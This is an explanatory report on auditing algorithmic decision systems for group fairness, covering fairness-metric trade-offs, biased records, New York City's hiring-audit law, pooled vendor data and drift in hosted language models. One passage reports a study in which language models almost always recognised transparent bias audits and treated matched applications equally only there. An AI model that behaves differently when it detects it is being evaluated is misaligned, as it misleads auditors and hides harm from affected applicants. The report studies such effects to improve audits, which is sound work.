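An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. A developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's, but the model would then wrongly flag 160 members of group B, and only half of that group's flags would be correct. Equal selection rates would be even harder to reconcile with accuracy. If the model flagged 500 people in each group, at least 300 of group B's flags would be wrong, because the group has only 200 true cases.

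In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the two groups have equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the equation gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. So most of the gap ProPublica reported would have appeared in any imperfect score that met Northpointe's criterion and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

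Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They required calibration in each group, the same average score *x* for true cases in both groups, and the same average score *y* for everyone else in both groups. A group with base rate *p* then has an overall average score of *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which calibration makes equal to *p*. If the base rates differ, this can hold for both groups only when *x* − *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every true case must then score 1 and everyone else 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

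### Near-equality is sometimes possible

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) showed that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) found that the conflict was often milder than the theorems suggest in experiments on 18 real datasets.

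The equation shows why. Suppose group A keeps its figures from the table but group B has a base rate of 40%. With a predictive value of 75% and a false negative rate of 20%, group B's false positive rate is about 18%. All three measures are then within five percentage points of group A's. If group B's base rate is 20% instead, no set of values within five points of group A's satisfies the equation. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that all their conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A deployer should therefore check its own base rates before concluding that it has to choose.

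An audit should also ask how the base rates were measured. Studies of reoffending usually rely on new arrests, because nobody can observe every crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the real ones, and some wrong predictions of reoffending will look correct.

### When the best predictor performs unequally

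In a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Pfohl and colleagues asked what a group test would show if the data were accurate and representative and the model were the best possible. The answer depends on how the groups differ.

In the simplest case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. Suppose the available information divides people into a high-risk type, 80% of whom are true cases, and a low-risk type, 20% of whom are. The model flags everyone in the high-risk type. Each group has 1,000 people, and the numbers are again invented.

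| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk type | 500 | 200 |
| Low-risk type | 500 | 800 |
| True cases | 500 | 320 |
| True cases missed | 100 (20%) | 160 (50%) |
| Wrong flags, out of those who are not true cases | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The model uses everything the data can reveal about each person, yet it misses half of group B's true cases and a fifth of group A's. The gap arises because more of group B's true cases look low-risk. To bring group B's false negative rate down to 20%, the developer would have to flag another 480 of its low-risk members, and 384 of those flags would be wrong, raising group B's false positive rate from 6% to 62%. That might be acceptable for a cheap and harmless check, but not for choosing whom to investigate for fraud.

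The other simple cases produce different patterns. The table shows what the best possible model guarantees if it has no information about group membership.

| How the groups differ | Invented example | What the best model equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Different characteristics, but the same risk for people who share them (covariate shift) | One group lives further from the clinic | Calibration |
| Same characteristics, different risk (outcome shift) | Both live equally far away, but only one has a reliable bus | Neither calibration nor error rates |
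| A condition is more common in one group but has the same signs (label shift) | A disease looks the same on everyone's X-ray | Error rates |
| A condition is equally common but has different signs (presentation shift) | A rash is harder to see on darker skin | Neither calibration nor error rates |

If the model's inputs include people's groups and it makes the best use of that information, it is calibrated in all four cases, but its error rates are not generally equal across groups in any of them. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

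Equal performance across groups can be a bad sign. If a disease is easier to see in one group, a good model should detect a larger share of cases there. A model with the same false negative rate in both groups may be missing cases in the easier group that it could have found.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary group test. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of characteristics, then compares the result with that group's actual result. In the example, one in five people in group B is of the high-risk type. Reweighting all 2,000 people to that mix gives a false negative rate of 50%, the same as group B's, so the different mix explains the gap. If a gap had remained, people with the same characteristics in different groups would have had different risks or received different scores.

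One study used California census data to test whether differences in recorded characteristics explain why a model performs differently across racial and ethnic groups. The first model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was true of 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of White people. Differences in recorded characteristics, such as occupation and education, explained much of the difference in its performance. A second model predicted who had public health insurance, and recorded characteristics generally did not explain the differences in its performance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the second model's predictions for nearly every group, so the groups seem to differ in ways that the other data do not capture.

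A controlled comparison can help explain a gap, but it cannot establish that a model is any good. Suppose the developer in the first example had mistakenly built a model that flagged only people of the low-risk type. It would miss 80% of group A's true cases and 50% of group B's, but the controlled gap would still be zero because the model would treat people of the same type alike.

### Records that leave people out

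So far the data have been representative. When people enter the records selectively, both the ordinary test and the controlled one can fail.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the records include 80% of the people in each group who are not true cases, but only half of the first group's true cases and a quarter of the second's. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 400 are true cases. The records would then show 200 true cases among 680 people in the first group (29%) and 100 among 580 in the second (17%). A model that fitted these records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. Testing the model on the same records would not reveal the error, because they leave out the same people.

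If a person's chance of being in the records depends only on characteristics that the model uses, the best model for the records is also the best for the population. Selection is more dangerous when that chance depends on the outcome itself, especially if it does so differently for each group. The evaluator can't tell from the records alone which of these has happened, so they have to find out how people got into the records.

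Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, studied arrests in Chicago and Seattle. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. But this compares only people whom officers chose to arrest. If officers arrest Black people for conduct they would overlook in others, more of the Black arrestees will have been in minor situations, where force is less likely, and the gap will look too small.

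To correct for this, the researchers estimated who was at risk of arrest. They looked at the officers who made the most arrests per shift and assumed these officers would arrest anyone whom a colleague on the same assignment would. Black people made up 56% of actual arrestees but only about 49% of potential ones. So for every 100 Black people arrested, officers arrested only about 75 non-Black people from an equally large pool of potential arrestees. On average, officers used force in 2.85 of those 100 arrests and in 1.74 of the 75. The corrected gap is 1.1 percentage points, twice the original. About 70% of it remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and type of offence.

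The result depends on the assumption about the busiest officers, and no AI was involved. But a fraud model creates the same problem if an organisation learns the truth only about the people it investigates. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* shows that the usual analysis of police records can severely understate discrimination or hide it entirely. Random checks on people the system did not flag, like DWP's, are the most reliable remedy.

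### How much do fairness metrics and bias tests disagree?

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how much different metrics contradict each other. Alsayed calculated accuracy and both error rates for several groups, using two face-recognition models, and combined the differences between the metrics into an index where zero means perfect agreement. Depending on the threshold, the index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

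These numbers are weak evidence. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a demographic trait. The index also seems to count agreement between metrics as disagreement. In the paper's example, accuracy and the two error rates all rank the groups in the same order from best to worst, but the printed formula gives an index of about 0.9 because it treats high accuracy as equivalent to a high error rate. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate reduces the index to 0.02.

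In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of disagreement, though between ready-made bias tests for language models rather than between the three criteria. They applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected bias, and the other two detected almost none because the models now usually answer those tests' direct questions neutrally.

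The eight tests did not agree on which models were more biased. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average. The direction of the bias also depended on the format. Models that had to choose between two equal job candidates tended to favour women, but when they wrote freely about people in various occupations, they tended to follow male stereotypes. In choices between working-class and elite candidates, the models picked the working-class candidate 273 times out of 278.

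Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to see whether the original ten had been too similar to rank. Several tests became more self-consistent, but their results still did not agree with each other, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, the researchers rebuilt the tests instead of running the original code, and with so few models they could rule out only strong agreement. Despite these limits, an employer could reasonably conclude that a single score of this type can reveal a bias but is a poor basis for choosing between two vendors.

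### Can controls explain injustice away?

A controlled comparison tests whether similar people get similar results. Critics object that the variables used to define similarity may be products of discrimination, in which case controlling for them hides the injustice.

The classic example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and White workers with the same schooling had the same right to transfer, so a comparison that controlled for schooling would have shown no gap. The Court still found discrimination, because the diploma had no bearing on the ability to do the work and the rule excluded capable Black workers who lacked one partly because of discrimination in schools.

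In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) measured this effect by having real hiring managers rate three sets of résumés. The first had distinctively White names. The second had distinctively Black names and equivalent work experience. The third also had distinctively Black names, but less experience, to reflect the discrimination that an earlier study had found in entry-level hiring. Managers rated the second set about the same as the first, and the third about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. An audit that controlled for experience would have found almost no gap, even though earlier discrimination had caused the difference in experience. Telling the managers about the earlier discrimination made little difference.

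In a later version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues describe a field experiment in which discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced applicants, which kept those applicants from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

Defenders of controls can reply that a raw gap is also misleading. It may come from differences in people's circumstances rather than from the model, and a developer who tries to remove it may flag hundreds of innocent people, as in the example of the two risk types. Some controls are also clearly relevant to the decision. For example, a doctor needs to know the size of a growth in a patient's lung, whatever caused it.

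*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) shows how an evaluator can take both concerns seriously. The researchers first looked for gaps, then checked whether other factors explained them, and accepted an explanation only if it reflected clinical need. One older risk calculator raised more false alarms for people who had not finished high school. These people tended to be older and to have larger growths, both signs of higher cancer risk, so the researchers considered the gap fair. They noted that the larger growths may have come from jobs such as welding. The working conditions may well have been unjust, but ignoring the growths would not help the patients.

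The researchers did not accept every factor that shrank a gap as an excuse for it. The Sybil model predicted lung cancer better for women than for men, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared people of similar height. But height has no strong link to lung cancer, so they did not accept it as an excuse.

Their most worrying result came from a third model, Venkadesh21. With the threshold set to give false alarms for 10% of cancer-free scans, the model detected 69% of cancers in scans from White participants and 39% in scans from Black participants. No factor they checked, including smoking and high blood pressure, explained the gap, and they classified it as unfair. The 39% figure is based on only 28 scans with cancer, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 60%. At a lower threshold that some screening programmes use, the detection rates were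 89% and 75%, and the intervals overlapped. The gap is a good reason to collect more data before relying on the model, but its size is very uncertain.

Both sides are right about different questions. A controlled gap shows whether a system treats people with the same recorded characteristics alike, and a raw gap shows how each group fared. If Duke Power had published only the controlled gap, it would have appeared to have no problem. An organisation should report both gaps and explain why each variable it controls for matters to the decision.

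### What a deployer should state before testing

With several criteria and many possible controls, an organisation that chooses after seeing the results can usually find a combination that looks good. Amsterdam's chosen measure, for example, showed a smaller gap than the false positive rate did. A deployer should therefore put five things in writing before it runs the test:

1. **The main criterion, and whom it protects.** *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an audit tool for clinical risk models, bases this choice on which error does the most harm. For a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, it gives priority to the rate of missed cases.
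2. **The comparison, and the gap that will trigger action.** The deployer should specify a difference or a ratio, because the choice can hide possible discrimination, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns.
3. **What "equally qualified" means.** Bohren and colleagues argue that every study of discrimination needs an explicit answer. It determines which controls are legitimate.
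4. **How people got into the data, and who is missing.** If the organisation doesn't know, it should say so.
5. **The smallest gap the test could detect.** This depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

A benefits office using the invented fraud model from the first section could choose to compare false positive rates, because honest claimants suffer the delay. It could promise to act if one group's rate was more than 1.25 times another's. It could control for the size of the payment, which affects how much a mistake would cost, but not for previous investigations, which may reflect its own staff's prejudices. When the test then showed that group B's rate was twice group A's, the office would have to act. It could not switch measures and call the model fair because the share of correct flags was nearly equal in the two groups.

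## What the audit should cover: one job, the whole system, the current version

A deployer that fixes its criterion in advance can still get a misleading answer if it tests the wrong thing. An employer might use one vendor's software to fill 50 different jobs, combine it with two other tools and receive unannounced updates. The auditor has to decide what counts as one system, and the same records can show a large gap or none depending on that decision.

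### The four-fifths rule

Under US guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate in hiring as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8). If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75, so the tool fails this standard test.

When few people apply, a low ratio can easily come about by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore also require a statistically significant difference:

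*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is the rate of the group being checked, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the share of all applicants in the two groups who were selected. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96. Three invented cases show why the test needs both conditions.

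| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | No, chance could explain it |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.08 | No, the gap is real but below the limit |
| 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 | 3.03 | Yes |

The rule can miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool selects nearly everyone. If the tool passes 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, but members of group B are five times as likely to be rejected.

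Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but its future role is uncertain because a 2025 executive order put this area of US discrimination law under scrutiny.

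### Two jobs that cancel out

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's tool for two jobs, and 500 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office job | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a *z* of 6.3, but the pooled results are equal for the two groups. That doesn't help someone in group B who wanted the warehouse job. Bommasani and colleagues give the extreme example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

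Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants for an easy job and 40% for a hard one, regardless of group. If 800 people from group A apply for the easy job and 200 for the hard one, while 200 from group B apply for the easy job and 800 for the hard one, the pooled rates are 72% and 48%. The impact ratio is again 0.67, this time because more of group B applied for the hard job.

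The federal guidelines avoid both problems by applying the rule to each job separately. But they were written when an investigator would normally look at one employer, and a software vendor may now screen applicants for hundreds.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one such vendor, pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

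The applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because a position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many to review by hand.

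Pymetrics researchers had earlier pooled all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but they did find such gaps when they tested each position separately.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio from the pooled rates | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
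| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The researchers also calculated aggregate ratios by averaging across positions, and the lowest of these, 0.84 for Black applicants, is still above 0.8.

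These percentages have different denominators. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746, since they required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The 25.9%, or 39,986 applications, is a share of all applications from Black applicants. It is much higher because the 82 positions were unusually popular. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

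The corrected figures use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 5% level, so perhaps four of the 82 positions are false alarms. The uncorrected figures may also matter, because a regulator could investigate any single employer whose position fails the test.

Grouping similar jobs still hid problems in individual positions. The impact ratio for Black applicants across all computer and mathematical positions was 0.81, which narrowly passed, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact even after correction.

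About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm, since they could not count affected people who didn't state their race or positions where too few applicants did. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may fare differently from those who don't.

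These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The new study doesn't establish why the gaps appeared. They may have appeared because the people who applied for a job differed from those on whom pymetrics had balanced the model. Similarly, chest X-ray models that were fair in Boston became less fair elsewhere.

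The results come from one vendor with an unusual method, and may not apply to software that reads résumés. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. So they can't say whether any employer could have justified its gap, or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

### Rejected everywhere

Testing one job at a time misses one kind of harm. Someone who applies to several employers may expect several independent chances, but those chances may not have been independent with pymetrics, which reused its game results for 330 days and had 42 models that each served more than one employer.

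Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and people were still rejected for every position they applied to more often than they would be if the decisions were independent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. In an earlier experiment with invented résumés at 108 large US companies, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently.

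The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of its applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the software did not shut any of them out completely. An employer could not tell from its own records whether applicants were being rejected everywhere, because it doesn't know where else they applied. Only the vendor, or a regulator with access to the vendor's data, can check this.

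### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, told the city council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers may use an automated tool only if it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. They must also publish information about the audit.

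An independent auditor has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio based on the median is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are from group A and 70 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

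Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They can't tell how many other employers were breaking New York City's AI hiring law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

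The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they use it for different jobs. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, appeared to share results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was used for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance seems to tell auditors to merge everything, which would have hidden the gaps in the pymetrics data.

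If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. Some generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither kind of data can show how real applicants fare. While the city was writing its rules, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat the "actual population of job seekers". Pooled data is also poorly suited to that purpose.

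Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and all of these low ratios were for racial or intersectional groups. But the law doesn't require an employer to act on such a result.

### What missing answers can hide

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The law requires auditors to leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the results.

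Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group. In the worst case for the group, all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected them all. In the best case, all *x* belong to it and the tool selected them all. The group's true selection rate must lie between these extremes:

*k*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

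Dividing both ends of the range for a group's selection rate by the most selected group's rate gives a range for its impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected 400 of 800 applicants from group A (50%) and 90 of 200 from group B (45%), and another 100 applicants did not answer. The reported ratio is 0.90. Depending on how many of those 100 belonged to group B and were selected, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 30% (90 of 300) to 63% (190 of 300), and its ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

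The people who left the question blank probably don't all belong to the same group. A milder assumption is that they are split between the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. Then 20 of the 100 belong to group B. Its selection rate is between 90 in 220 (41%) and 110 in 220 (50%), and its ratio is between 0.82 and 1.00.

Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the audits that reported how many answers were missing. Under the first, 70% of the impact ratios could actually have been below 0.8, and under the second, 28% could. These are percentages of results that were too uncertain to rule out a failure, not of tools that failed. The calculation also holds the other groups' rates fixed, although missing answers could change those too.

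An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows whether the tool selected the people who didn't answer. If it selected 40 of the 100 and rejected 60, group B can have at most 60 more rejections, so its lowest possible selection rate is 90 in 260 (35%) instead of 30%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people who didn't answer, although the law doesn't require it.

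### Enforcement in New York

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The agency relied on complaints, but many never reached it. DLA Piper reports that when the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. The agency found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, describes similar failings, although DCI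 conducts these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general, but that may not mean more cases about hiring software.

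Better enforcement would bring more audits and more complete ones, but it would not fix the choice of what to test. An audit can pool 20 employers, leave out everyone who didn't state their race, and still comply fully with the law.

### The case for pooling

Pooling gives a larger sample, which is a serious argument for it. The average position in the pymetrics data drew roughly 90 applications from people who gave their race as Black and 365 from people who gave it as White. If a model selected 40% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones, a significance test would detect the gap only about 40% of the time. Some of the 690 positions that passed the test for Black applicants therefore probably had gaps too. An employer with only 20 applicants for a job can hardly test that job at all.

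Pooled data would help if the gap runs in the same direction everywhere, for example because one of the games disadvantages a group in every job. It doesn't help with gaps that vary by job, which were to be expected because pymetrics trained its models on different employers' staff.

An auditor can keep most of the benefit by calculating the gap within each job first, then reporting both the average gap and how widely the gaps vary. For the easy and hard jobs above, the average would correctly be zero. For the warehouse and office jobs, the average would also be zero, but the variation would reveal the two gaps of 20 percentage points in opposite directions. The methods for small groups described earlier also work for small jobs.

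The extra work is a weaker argument against auditing each job separately. Once an auditor has the records, sorting them by job takes little effort, although someone has to read the results and follow up on the failures.

Employers also have reasons to keep the results for individual jobs confidential, since they could attract lawsuits or reveal how a company hires. Bommasani and colleagues published results for 156 employers without naming any. Their agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information but not block publication. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. An employer deciding whether to keep a tool for its warehouse jobs needs the warehouse results, even if they are imprecise, and can use the vendor's pooled results as a supplement.

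### Several tools, one decision

Many employers use more than one tool, and each can pass a test that the whole process fails. Suppose one tool advances 60% of group A and 51% of group B, and a second tool then selects 50% of the group A members who advanced and 42.5% of the group B members who advanced. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, but the whole process selects 30% of group A and 21.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.72.

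Language models can also influence each other when several of them work on the same case. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied teams of five copies of one model that rate how urgently an emergency patient needs care on a five-level scale. The copies first answered independently, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into a decision. The study used five models and organised the discussion in four ways. Either every copy could read all the others' answers, or the copies formed a ring, a chain or a hub with spokes.

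They ran 120 real cases through each of the 20 combinations, changing only the patient's stated race. Every combination gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care, on average, than the White version. The gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, and the largest is equivalent to moving seven patients in 100 up one level.

An audit of the individual model would not have predicted the team's gap. The team's gap was larger than the gap in the independent answers in 12 combinations, smaller in seven and the same in one. With the model Qwen3 in a chain, it nearly doubled, from 0.033 to 0.064. With Mistral in a hub, it fell by more than half, from 0.056 to 0.025. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that teamwork never removes the bias fits their data, but teamwork sometimes reduced the bias considerably.

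Telling the final step to be fair, or removing all mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02. The earlier answers already contained the difference, in urgency levels and test orders that looked ordinary. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the text that every copy received eliminated the gap with little effect on accuracy, but this may not work when other details in a record reveal a patient's race.

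The study is small, uses cases from a single source and reports no significance tests for individual combinations. However, the direction of the gap was very consistent. Across 60 repeated runs, it favoured the Black version 57 times and was zero three times. A gap between men and women also appeared during the discussion, but this is weak evidence of harm because it rests on ten cases and vanished before the final decision.

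They recommend running the complete system on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions. This is the same kind of test as changing the name on a résumé, so it can't replace a group test on real outcomes, but a hospital can do it before using the system on patients.

The whole system also includes the model's instructions and the format in which it receives cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models and found that being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models almost always recognised transparent audits. In those audits, they rated otherwise identical applications as equal, whether the detail that differed was race or a hobby. An auditor who sends a model obviously matched pairs may therefore learn only how it behaves in audits. It is safer to put realistic applications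 through the employer's own software.

### The same name, a different model

An audit under New York's law can serve as evidence for up to a year. That may be reasonable for software that an employer runs itself and changes only deliberately, but employers that use a language model through a provider's online service don't control when the model changes.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. The models had to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Facchini kept the business pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university, with the names indicating gender and origin. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

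Only one of the four models from the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. Facchini sent it identical text on both dates. On average, the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. It also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names in 2025, but not in 2026.

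Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly once the analysis allowed for the small number of names and for multiple tests. This is reasonable evidence that the model's overall pattern of bias changed, but only weak evidence about which biases did. Facchini can't tell what OpenAI altered, if anything. The 2025 responses also don't record which model produced them, so the model has to be inferred from the code that requested them.

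Changes can happen faster than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 increased its preference for elite universities from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, and this change did stay significant after correction. GPT-4.1's preference hardly moved over the same five weeks. But Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so nobody knows how much the results normally vary.

Replacing a model can change the form of a bias as well as its size. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

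An old audit can still be a useful warning. All the models favoured elite universities in every round of the main test, so a fund that had found this bias in 2025 would have been right to expect it in 2026. But the fund could not have relied on the effect being the same size. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference for elite universities is unfair, since education is not a legally protected characteristic.

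Providers don't promise enough notice to cover a year. OpenAI and Mistral state six months for their main models and Anthropic states 60 days, while Google states no notice period for its stable models. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who kept using the old name got a different model. Google announced this in its changelog, which an employer would have had to read to find out.

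Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, and that organisations repeat their audits whenever a model changes. Since some changes go unannounced, an employer should also rerun a fixed set of test applications regularly. It should run the set several times at the start to learn how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. If a later run falls outside that range, the employer can no longer assume that its old group results describe the tool, and should test the outcomes of real applicants again.

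## Recording gaps and deciding what to do about them

When a test finds a gap, someone has to decide what to do about it and may later have to show what they knew and why they made that decision. A gap record helps them do both.

### One invented entry

The benefits office in the section on unfair gaps had promised to act if one group's false positive rate was more than 1.25 times another's, and then found a ratio of 2. Its gap record might look like this.

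| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | A and B, from claimants' own answers. The test excludes the 6% who did not answer |
| Metric | False positive rate: honest claimants flagged, out of all honest claimants |
| Result | 10% for group A (95 of 950) and 20% for group B (180 of 900), a ratio of 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 8.3% to 12.1% for group A, 17.5% to 22.7% for group B, 1.6 to 2.5 for the ratio |
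| Threshold | The model flags scores of 0.60 or more |
| Version | Model 3.2, on requests from January to June 2026 |
| Date of test | 14 September 2026 |
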